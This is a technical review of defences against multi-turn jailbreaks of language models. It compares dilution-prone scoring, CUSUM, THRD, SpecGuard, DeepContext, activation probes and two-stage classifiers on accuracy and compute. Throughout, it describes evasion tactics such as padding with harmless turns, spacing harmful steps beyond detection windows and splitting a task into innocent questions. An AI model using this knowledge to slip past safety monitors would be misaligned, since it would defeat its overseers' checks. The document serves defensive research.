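This score is below 0.7, so the request goes through. The same four matches would have blocked the request in a conversation of up to nine turns, but at ten turns the score falls to 0.68. This is dilution, the weakening of a detector's signal as harmless text is added around the harmful part. In Corll's own results, 15 of the 54 missed attacks opened with harmless turns that lowered the share of matches.

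The designer could add up the scores without dividing, so that harmless turns no longer hide harmful ones. But the total could never go down, so any long enough conversation would set off an alarm, even with a harmless user. Suppose such a user triggers a match of 0.3 once every 20 turns. The total passes 0.7 at the third match, around turn 60. Raising the threshold to 2 only postpones the false alarm to the seventh match, around turn 140.

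CUSUM, the running total that SafeDream uses to time its alarms, is a compromise between these two. With plain turn scores, each turn adds its score minus the allowance $\kappa$, so a turn that scores zero lowers the total, though never below zero. Without that floor, an attacker could open with many harmless turns to push the total far below zero, offsetting the scores of later harmful turns.

The next table compares the rules on four invented conversations, with $\kappa = 0.1$. All turns not mentioned score zero.

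| Conversation | Weighted average | Corll's formula | Plain sum | Highest CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, 4 turns, all 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Attack, 40 turns, last four 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.545 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Attack, 40 turns, every tenth 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmless, 200 turns, every twentieth 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

With the alarm set at 1, CUSUM catches the attack at the end of a long conversation as easily as the short one, and it doesn't flag the harmless user, whom the plain sum ranks above all three attackers. But CUSUM misses the attack with widely spaced steps, because each step adds 0.4 and the quiet turns that follow cancel it. The total keeps climbing only while the average score is above the allowance, and it climbs slowly if the average is only just above. At an average of 0.15 per turn, the total takes 20 turns to reach 1, so CUSUM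 misses an attack that finishes in five. A security engineer whose ordinary questions average 0.15 would set off the alarm at turn 20, because the total still drifts upward for anyone whose normal work scores above the allowance.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same test to the words of a single prompt, to find text that a computer has optimized to break a model. A negative allowance improved F1 with all six models tested. That can work for a prompt because it ends soon, but in an open-ended conversation it would raise the total at every ordinary turn. The paper also describes how CUSUM can estimate where the change began, by taking the last point at which the total was zero. In a conversation, this would give a human reviewer a place to start reading.

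CUSUM improved SafeDream's F1 only slightly, from 0.879 to 0.891. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and alarms came earlier. CUSUM made the detector less likely to raise an alarm, and a higher threshold without CUSUM might have had much the same effect. The attacks in this test average about five turns, and the harmless conversations have similar lengths, so the results are also weak evidence about the long conversations for which the allowance matters most.

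### Combining the message, the history and the reply

If each turn's score comes from its message alone, five questions that are harmless individually but dangerous together produce a total near zero. *THRD* describes a defence that also judges the history and the replies. It needs no training because it prompts an existing language model for all of these judgments.

At turn $i$, THRD first gives the new message a rating $R_i$ from 1 to 5. A separate check reads the whole conversation and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. It looks for role-play set up by the user, a shift towards more sensitive subjects, and earlier turns that form steps towards a harmful goal. After the model answers, another check judges whether the reply could help someone do harm, but only in certain cases, such as when the message had a medium rating or the conversation has gone on for a while.

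THRD then combines the new rating with the two verdicts from the previous turn:

$$F_i = R_i + \Big(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha h^2 + \beta r^2}.$$

The value $h$ is zero if the history looked safe and a fixed positive number if it didn't, and $r$ works the same way for the last reply. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much $h$ and $r$ count. The bracket shrinks from 1 to 0 as the rating rises from 1 to 5, so earlier turns matter most when the current message looks mild and have no effect when it is already rated 5.

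THRD answers normally for scores up to 2, answers cautiously for scores above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses for anything higher. For example, suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and each bad verdict counts as 2 (these values are invented). A message rated 2 gets a normal answer if the conversation has been clean. If the history looked unsafe, the score is $2 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$, and THRD answers cautiously. If the last reply was also bad, the score is about 4.1 and THRD refuses.

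THRD also applies a penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns. The penalty is meant to catch escalation, but the condition as printed includes three equal scores, so a conversation whose score never changes is penalized too. After THRD refuses once, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

THRD's numerical memory therefore consists of only two verdicts, a few recent scores and a record of whether it has already refused. Anything older affects the decision only because the history check rereads the full text.

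*THRD* reports attack success rates between 0.2% and 4.0% for two automated multi-turn attacks on two small models. Without a defence, the rates were between 73% and 100%. The researchers then removed parts of the system and repeated one of the attacks on Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Message rating only, without history or reply checks | 33.30% |
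| Without the history check | 26.07% |
| Without the message rating | 25.37% |
| Without the reply check | 17.07% |
| Without lasting refusal | 5.15% |
| Complete THRD | 1.59% |

Rating messages one at a time stopped more than half of the attacks. THRD stopped most of the rest only when it also used the history and the replies, which is good evidence that they matter. The order of the earlier turns seemed less important. When the researchers shuffled the history before the check, the success rate of the other attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. But defences that judged each turn separately had already done well against that attack, so there was little room for order to make a difference.

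THRD caught nearly all the attacks within three turns, so these tests don't require a long memory. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker, because it comes from XSTest, a set of single requests that tests neither the history nor the lasting refusal. THRD refused 12.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest on one model and 18.8% on the other, in each case 2.8 percentage points more than the model refused without it. One mistaken refusal would end the conversation for a harmless user thirty turns into a project, and XSTest can't measure how often that would happen.

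### Written rules about the order of events

SpecGuard, the rule-based detector built by Li and colleagues, keeps a set of flags and uses no language model. It reduces each turn to 15 possible facts. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful aim or asks the model to continue. Seven describe the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or refuses effectively. The other two link the turn to its history by recording whether the conversation currently concerns a harmful aim and whether an earlier turn set up the aim that the user now refers to. SpecGuard determines which facts hold by matching fixed text patterns in English and Chinese.

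Ten rules then define a violation. Li and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of the rules reads

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful aim} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{detailed help})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". A program follows this rule with three states. It starts in a waiting state. If the user states a harmful aim at turn 3, the program moves to an alert state, even if the model refuses. If the user asks the model to continue at turn 4 and the proposed reply gives detailed help, the program moves to a violation state and SpecGuard holds the reply back. If turn 4 is about something else, the program returns to waiting.

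Four of the rules concern a single turn and need only two states each, while the other six link neighbouring turns and need three each. The programs for all ten rules can be in at most $2^4 \times 3^6 = 11{,}664$ combinations of states, which fit into 14 bits of memory. SpecGuard needs additional memory for the history facts and the evidence behind each flag.

The small memory has a gap, because one unrelated turn can reset the rule above. The history facts partly fill this gap by carrying an earlier aim forward, provided the aim still counts as active and the new request involves the same type of harm. But if a user splits a task into technical questions and never reveals the purpose, there may be no harmful aim to record.

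| Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | F1, single-turn rules only | F1, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.877 | 0.939 |

SpecGuard detected attacks from SafeMTData using text patterns, while Corll's patterns caught none from the same source. This counts against Corll's conclusion that only a language model can detect this kind of escalation. SpecGuard probably succeeded because it looks for dangerous subjects and for replies that give practical detail, whereas Corll's patterns search the user's messages for phrases typical of manipulation. So what a system records at each turn can matter more than the formula that combines the records.

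Li and colleagues also prove that their programs raise an alarm exactly when the recorded facts satisfy one of the rules. Each alarm lists the rule, the turns and the words that triggered it, which makes it far easier to review than a score such as 0.83. The proof doesn't cover how the patterns turn language into facts. If the patterns fail to recognize a harmful aim, the programs will apply the rules correctly to an inaccurate record. Li and colleagues developed the rules on other datasets and fixed them before the evaluation, which makes the high scores more credible. They didn't test the system against attackers who know the patterns and choose their words to avoid them.

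### Are most multi-turn attacks just repeated tries?

All these designs assume that the earlier turns contribute something to the attack. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, dispute this. As Corll summarizes their argument, a multi-turn attack is roughly equivalent to trying a single-turn attack again and again, and its success follows the curve

$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck},$$

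where $k$ is the number of attempts.

Independent tries would produce a curve like this. If each try works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k = 1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = -\ln(1-p).$$

With $p = 20\%$, an attacker succeeds 67% of the time within five tries and 89% within ten. An $A$ below 1 allows for requests that never work. The fit is only suggestive, since any process with diminishing returns can produce a similar curve.

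If the argument is right, a defender may need little more than a count of attempts. Corll's formula includes a version of this count, adding 0.7 to the score when a user sends four or more very similar messages in a row. Corll describes this bonus as close to the threshold, but it reaches the threshold even without any suspicious phrase. A student who pastes in the same essay four times with small corrections could therefore reach it.

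Some later research supports the idea that the number of attempts matters. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, giving each the same number of turns and retries. Some lost much of their advantage, so part of their reported success had come from more searching. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could also rival elaborate methods for inventing new ones. But each sample was itself a multi-turn conversation, so this shows that repeating a multi-turn attack helps, and the turns may still matter.

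Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested more directly how much the earlier messages contribute. They reran successful attacks without the opening messages and found that, on average, about the last half of the messages was enough to get equally far. For five-turn attacks, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. It would have been 20% if the final message alone had been enough. Many of the earlier turns are therefore unnecessary, but usually not all of them.

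Other findings do not fit the argument well. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per request and still found more weaknesses with multi-turn conversations than with single prompts, although that comparison depends on how good the single prompts were. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that models' internal states represented the harmful output as less harmful after a gradual escalation than after a direct request. When the models received only the last message of the escalation, their internal states were different again. Retrying a single prompt would not cause such a shift.

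The answer probably varies with the model and the task. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found this variation. Multi-turn search beat single-turn search only in some cases, though later turns always uncovered additional failures. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content got different results depending on whether it arrived in one message or several, and that protection against one form didn't guarantee protection against the other.

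Even if Yang and colleagues are right about why attacks succeed, counting attempts only helps if the detector can recognize them. This is easy when the user keeps asking and the model keeps refusing. In the THRD experiment, ending the conversation after one refusal lowered the attack success rate from 5.15% to 1.59%, so remembering a refusal does help. Removing the history check had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 26.07%. When a user splits a task into innocent-looking questions, the model may answer all of them, so a count of failed attempts stays at zero.

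## The computing cost and delay of reading the whole conversation

THRD and SafeDream reread the whole conversation at every turn, and so does any guard model that receives the full transcript each time. *DeepContext* calls this approach "fundamentally unscalable" for live use, because the computation needed for attention, a central step in language models, grows with the square of the text's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* gives much the same reason for its design. Both papers come from security vendors, Highflame and Zscaler, and both propose a detector that needs less computation. They treat the growth from rereading and the growth from attention as one problem, but the two need separate estimates.

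### How much text a detector reads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose every turn, message and reply together, has $L$ tokens. A detector that rereads everything processes $L$ tokens at turn 1, $2L$ at turn 2 and so on, so over $n$ turns it processes

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = L\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

In a conversation of 40 turns of 500 tokens each, a detector that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes $500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 40) = 500 \times 820 = 410{,}000$ tokens. A detector with a sliding window of five turns processes 95,000 tokens, with 5,000 over the first four turns and 2,500 at each of the other 36. A detector that reads each turn only once processes 20,000.

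| Length of conversation | Full history at every turn | Last five turns | Each turn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 27,500 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 40 turns | 410,000 | 95,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 turns | 10,050,000 | 495,000 | 100,000 |

The window saves much more computation in a long conversation than in a short one. Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes $(n+1)/2$ times as much computation as reading each turn once, where $n$ is the number of turns. That is 5.5 times as much for 10 turns and about 100 times as much for 200.

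### Why attention grows with the square of the length

The sum above counts the same amount of computation for every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a token takes more computation when there is more text around it. The attention step compares each token with the others to work out which of them affect its meaning. With $N$ tokens there are about $N^2$ pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. The Zscaler paper gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. That is 6,144 tokens, or 37.7 million pairs in every layer of the model.

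But attention is only part of the work. The rest of the network does the same amount for every token, however long the text is. For a model with $P$ parameters, $l$ layers and internal vectors of $d$ numbers, the average number of operations per token is roughly

$$2P + 2\,l\,d\,N.$$

Cunningham and colleagues include the first term in their cost estimates but leave out the second, attention. For a guard model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common shape at this size, the first term is 16 billion operations per token. At 20,000 tokens, the full length of the 40-turn conversation, attention adds about 5 billion. The two terms become equal only at around 61,000 tokens. Over all 40 rereadings, attention accounts for less than a fifth of the operations.

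For a guard of this size, the quadratic growth in attention's compute is a minor problem at 40 turns. Rereading the same text uses more compute, and an operator can avoid most of that. The vendors' argument is stronger for small models, where the rest of the network uses so little compute that attention accounts for most of the total after a few thousand tokens.

### Prefix caching

In most guard models that are language models, each token's internal values depend only on the text up to that point. When a new turn is added to the end of the transcript, the values already computed for earlier turns are therefore still correct. Prefix caching stores those values so that the model has to process only the new text.

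With caching, the guard in the example processes 20,000 tokens instead of 410,000. Attention still has to compare the new tokens with the old ones, but the total work falls to about a nineteenth. At 150 trillion operations per second, roughly half the rated speed of the A100 chip used for the DeepContext timings, rereading the history at turn 40 would take nearly three seconds, while processing only the new turn would take about a tenth of a second. These are arithmetic estimates, and they leave out the time real systems spend moving data and waiting in queues.

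For Llama Guard 3-8B, the stored results take up about 130 kilobytes of memory per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens. The operator has to keep them for every open conversation while waiting for the user's next message. If the operator deletes them to make room, the guard has to read the whole history again when the user returns.

Caching also works only if the text is identical from the first token onwards, and a sliding window can prevent this. When the window moves, the oldest turn drops out. The stored results for the remaining turns depended on that turn, so the guard has to process all 2,500 tokens in the window from scratch. With a cached full history, it processes only the 500 new tokens each turn, a fifth as many. The window still needs less memory and fewer comparisons, and an operator can move it in jumps, say once every five turns, so that the cache remains useful in between.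 Putting a newly written summary at the start of the transcript also makes the stored results unusable.

Anthropic's classifiers show that reading in context is practical in a real product. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with keeping the compute for their batch-by-batch checks manageable. Their exchange classifier, the first version to read replies in context, ran on production traffic even though it needed more compute. Rereading still takes a lot of compute, and it becomes a serious obstacle when histories are extremely long, when the operator can't keep the cache, or when the detector uses a model that reads in both directions, because its results for old text change whenever new text arrives.

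### The delay a user notices

The operator's bill depends on the total computation, while the delay depends on which steps the user has to wait for. A check that runs before the main model starts adds its full running time to the wait for the first word. If the check runs alongside the main model, the user may notice no delay, but the operator pays to generate the start of some replies that the check then blocks.

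Holding back a reply delays the user far more than the check itself does. Suppose the main model writes a reply of 400 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and would normally show each word as it appears. If the detector has to read the complete reply first, as TurnGate does, the user waits eight seconds before seeing anything. A check of 19 or 125 milliseconds adds little to that wait. Checking in batches of 25 tokens would reduce the wait to half a second plus the time for one check, but the user would already have seen the first batches when a later one set off the alarm.

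### One update per turn

DeepContext avoids rereading by keeping a fixed-size state. A small language model converts each user message into a vector $e_t$ that emphasizes words relevant to known kinds of attack. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then updates a state of 2,048 numbers:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state based on the current message, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The network computes $z_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each old value to replace. A classifier then takes both the new state and the current message as input, so it can catch an openly harmful message even when the history is clean. The detector doesn't reread earlier messages, so turn 200 takes the same amount of computation as turn 2.

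The test set had 210 attacks, with a median of 7 turns, and 800 harmless conversations, with a median of 4. DeepContext had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86, for an F1 of 0.84. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The table compares it with four language models used as guards. Each judged either the full history or only the last five turns.

| Detector | Average delay per turn | F1, full history | F1, last five turns |
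|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 19 ms | 0.84 (running state) | not applicable |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 43 ms | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 64 ms | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 125 ms | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 317 ms, including network | 0.58 | 0.65 |

None of the four did better with the full history than with a five-turn window. *DeepContext* attributes this to dilution. If that's right, rereading the whole conversation took more computing and detected less. But a five-turn window covers most of a seven-turn attack, so the result is weak evidence of what the window would miss in a 40-turn conversation.

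DeepContext's speed advantage is real but hard to quantify. The paper gives Granite Guardian's delay as 125 ms in a table and 1,430 ms in the discussion, without explaining the difference. DeepContext is about 7 times as fast by the first figure and about 75 times as fast by the second. The commercial cloud services took between 77 and 235 ms, but those times, like the one for GPT-5 nano, include sending the message over a network, while DeepContext ran locally. Two small classifiers that don't track the conversation took only 4 ms, and one of them, Llama Prompt Guard 2, had an F1 of 0.67, equal to the best of the larger guards.

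A delay of 43 to 125 ms is not "prohibitive" when a reply takes seconds to write, though the paper describes the open guard models' delays that way. It also gives only an average delay for each detector. To support the claim that full-history checks don't scale, the vendor would have to show how the delay rises from turn 5 to turn 50, with and without caching. DeepContext's low hardware requirements are more convincing. It needs 2 gigabytes of memory, and it took the same 19 ms on a much cheaper chip and 474 ms on an ordinary processor with no graphics chip.

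### Encoding the turns separately

The Zscaler detector keeps more of the conversation than DeepContext does. A language model with 278 million parameters first encodes each user and assistant message separately, producing one summary vector for the message and one vector for each token. A smaller network then compares the summaries to find patterns such as escalation, and can look up individual tokens in any message.

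The saving comes from not comparing every token with every other. Encoding 24 messages of 256 tokens separately takes

$$24 \times 256^2 \approx 1.6 \text{ million}$$

pairs per layer instead of 37.7 million, a reduction of 24 times. The second network adds fewer than 160,000 in each of its four layers. And since the encoding of a message doesn't depend on the others, an operator could store it and encode only what is new at each turn.

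On a benchmark of 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them attacks, the detector had an F1 of 0.939, a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger general-purpose model, had an F1 of 0.869 and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The comparison favours the smaller detector because some of the 98,626 conversations it was trained on came from the same collections as the test. Its developers did remove close matches between the two sets.

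The developers also tested simpler versions, which give an idea of how much accuracy each saving costs:

| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Compares summaries, can't look up tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks up tokens, doesn't compare summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Complete detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the recall. Looking up tokens adds little recall but nearly halves the false alarms, perhaps because a summary alone can't always distinguish an attack from a harmless conversation that develops the same way.

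The experiments measured accuracy, not speed, so the efficiency claim rests on the count of pairs. The average conversation in the benchmark had only about 2,000 tokens, far fewer than in the worked example. The detector also cuts each message off after 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns if the user and the assistant alternate. In the 40-turn conversation, it would discard everything before turn 29 and read at most 512 tokens from each remaining turn. It therefore needs little computation partly because it ignores text, as any sliding window does.

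### Shortening the transcript

An operator who already uses a guard model can shorten what it reads. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tested three formats for compressing a conversation into one message: bullet points, a numbered list and lines of Python code. Kim trained the guard to classify conversations compressed in each format. All three formats keep the user's messages word for word and omit the replies, which are usually much longer. Omitting the replies accounts for most of the 94.6% reduction in length, from an average of 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173.

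If the same reduction applied to the 40-turn example, rereading the list at every turn would take about 22,000 tokens in total, not much more than reading each full turn once. The total would still grow quadratically with the number of turns, but it would be much smaller. Prefix caching would also work, because new messages go at the end of the list.

The 93.8% recall that Corll cites is the best of nine combinations of guard and format. The table shows the average recall over three training runs on the 2,037 attacks in the test:

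| Guard model | Full conversation | Bullet points | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

In the other eight combinations, the shortened version did worse than the full conversation. Replacing the bullet points with numbers, without changing the words, reduced Qwen3Guard's recall from 93.8% to 33.6%. A method this sensitive to formatting may behave unpredictably with new attacks. Kim also gives no false positive rates for the main test, so a guard that flagged nearly everything would have scored very well. On a smaller set of 93 harmless conversations, Kim measured a false positive rate of 1.1% to 2.2%, but only for LlamaGuard, which did worst in the main test.

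Kim also reports that training needed 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, a 93-fold reduction. A language model used nearly half of the 15.7 million to write replies for conversations that lacked them. Where the replies already exist, the reduction is about 50-fold.

Kim acknowledges that leaving out the replies can hide the fact that a model has begun to comply, and that nobody has tested the method against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could get the model to state the dangerous part and then refer to it only as "the second option", leaving almost nothing suspicious in the list.

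### Probes that reuse the main model's work

All these detectors process the text separately from the main model, which has to read the conversation anyway in order to answer it. In doing so it computes activations, the internal vectors that represent each token in its context. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as its input. In the simplest kind, the score at token $t$ is

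$$z_t = w^\top x_t + b,$$

where $x_t$ holds the activations and training determines the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Since the main model has already used attention to compute $x_t$, the vector can reflect something the user wrote thirty turns earlier. The probe gets the benefit of the full history without reading any of it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

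The probe still has to combine its scores over many tokens. Anthropic's version keeps a moving average, so its own state is a single number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a more flexible probe can be nearly as cheap. Their attention probe gives each token a value $v_j$, for how harmful it looks, and a score $s_j$, for how much it should count. The result is a weighted average that the probe can update when the next token arrives:

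$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} e^{s_j}}.$$

Updating the average requires storing only $A_n$ and the running sum in its denominator, so the work grows linearly with the conversation's length rather than quadratically. If the main model uses prefix caching, it doesn't recompute the activations for earlier turns, so the operator has to store these two numbers with the cache, which takes almost no space.

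Detectors that use less computing are somewhat less accurate on multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with Gemini models that read the text and classified it, using requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Detector | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Ordinary short coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
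| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.4% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 26.3% | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Simple probe, average over all tokens | 63.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% |

The chosen probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It flagged fewer harmless security conversations, but there seem to have been only 61 of these, which would make the difference five conversations. The attacks were synthetic and became openly malicious by the end, so they may be easier to detect than a harmful task split into parts that all look innocent.

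Only someone with access to the main model's internals can use a probe. A company that uses the model through a provider's interface usually doesn't have that access, so separate detectors such as DeepContext are still useful. The probe is also fitted to one model's activations, so the operator must retrain it when the model changes.

### Handing doubtful cases to a costlier check

A cheap detector doesn't have to make the final decision. In a two-stage check, it examines everything and passes doubtful cases to a more accurate and more expensive one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per case, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of cases goes on to the second, the average cost is

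$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues first built such a system from two language models, the smaller using about a third as much compute as the larger. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. With $c_2 = 1$, the total compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, more than three quarters of it for the first stage. They then replaced the smaller model with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth as much, which matches the reported saving of about eightfold.

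The finished system works while the model is writing. The probe follows every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, so the operator can set the probe's threshold low. This is useful because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Combining the two was also more accurate than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

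| Anthropic's system | Cost, with the older system as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 is a percentage of the older classifiers' compute, not the main model's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's original system added 23.7% to the main model's compute, assuming prefix caching. If the older system in the table had about the same overhead, the newest one would add around 0.8%, but this figure is rough because the systems protected different models. Only part of the saving comes from the two-stage design. A newer, better optimized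 classifier reduced compute about threefold by itself.

The refusal rates in the last column aren't all directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, which Sharma and colleagues measured as the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. But the older system in the 2026 comparison refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the newest one. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran on a month of real traffic without acting on its verdicts, while the other figures in that comparison come from the first week of actual use. Of every 10,000 queries, about 550 went to the second stage and 5 counted as refused. Some of those 5 may have been real attacks, so the 0.05% isn't a false positive rate. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,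 and a broader policy would probably lead to more refusals.

Making the system use less compute doesn't seem to have weakened it, but the evidence is limited. Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the newest system. At the previous system's rate, they would have found between one and two. Experts working outside the reward programme found ways to get detailed answers to all the target questions from the version with two language models, though this took great effort and automated tools.

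Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe lets a request through if it scores below the lower threshold and raises the alarm if it scores above the upper one. A Gemini model decides the cases in between. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini, the combined error was lower than for either detector alone, although the wide margins of error overlap. They say that a combination that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash. Passing on 8% of cases would suggest a cost of about a twelfth of Flash's, so the two figures probably describe different settings. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the paper reports error rates on test sets and gives no refusal rate for live traffic.

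A two-stage check can miss attacks that the second stage would have caught, because the second stage never runs on cases that the first has confidently passed. The check can also cause delays in long conversations. If the second stage first runs at turn 30, it has no cache for the earlier turns and must process 15,000 tokens at once. This happens in only a small share of conversations, so it adds little to the operator's costs, but a security engineer whose ordinary questions the probe often rates as doubtful would be among those who wait.

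## Handling conversations and accounts that keep growing

Caching reduces the computation needed to read long histories, but every language model has a maximum input length, and its accuracy may fall well before that limit. When a history is too long for a detector, the operator has to leave something out by cutting the text off at a fixed length, using a sliding window or summarizing. The problem is larger when an attacker spreads a task over separate conversations, because an account can collect thousands of messages over several months.

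### A limit of 512 tokens

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BAGEL, a detector that averages the scores of some or all of its nine small classifiers. Each classifier is a version of Prompt Guard 2 trained on a different collection of single prompts. Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens, barely more than one turn in the earlier example of 40 turns with 500 tokens each.

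The researchers tested BAGEL and several other detectors on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. The detectors received either the whole conversation as one text, which BAGEL cut to 512 tokens if it was longer, or one turn at a time. When they received single turns, one flagged turn was enough to flag the conversation.

| Detector | Input | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
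|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Whole conversation | 10.6% | 74.8% | 0.660 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | One turn at a time | 5.4% | 89.4% | 0.648 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Whole conversation | 15.5% | 50.8% | 0.704 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | One turn at a time | 18.0% | 59.7% | 0.664 |
| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 83.5% | 10.0% | 0.258 |
| ShieldGemma | One turn at a time | 77.5% | 19.6% | 0.312 |
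| ToxicDetector | Whole conversation | 48.6% | 6.7% | 0.647 |

Hassan and colleagues highlight BAGEL's F1 of 0.660, which is higher than that of much larger models but close to the score of about 0.65 that a detector would get in this test by flagging every conversation. ToxicDetector has the same F1 and would be far more practical to use, since it flagged only one in fifteen harmless conversations.

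These results don't isolate the effect of the 512-token limit, because they combine conversations that fit within it with conversations that BAGEL had to cut. BAGEL's classifiers also had no multi-turn conversations in their training data. The effect of a cut depends on which end of the text the software removes. If it removes the end, the detector receives the innocent opening of a gradual attack but not the request. If it removes the beginning, the detector may receive a request for "the second one" without the list it refers to.

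Reading one turn at a time avoids most cuts, but it gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. False alarms add up just as an attacker's repeated tries do. If each harmless turn has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 5% after five turns, 33% after 40 and 87% after 200. This is probably one reason BAGEL flagged more harmless conversations when it read them turn by turn.

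### What windows and summaries forget

A sliding window always includes the latest message, so a long innocent opening can't push the final request out of view. But it can miss an attack whose steps are far apart. If an attacker asks for parts of a task at turns 3, 15 and 27, a five-turn window never contains more than one of them. A 25-turn window can contain all three, but it also includes 22 other turns, and the extra text may weaken detection, as it seemed to in the DeepContext tests.

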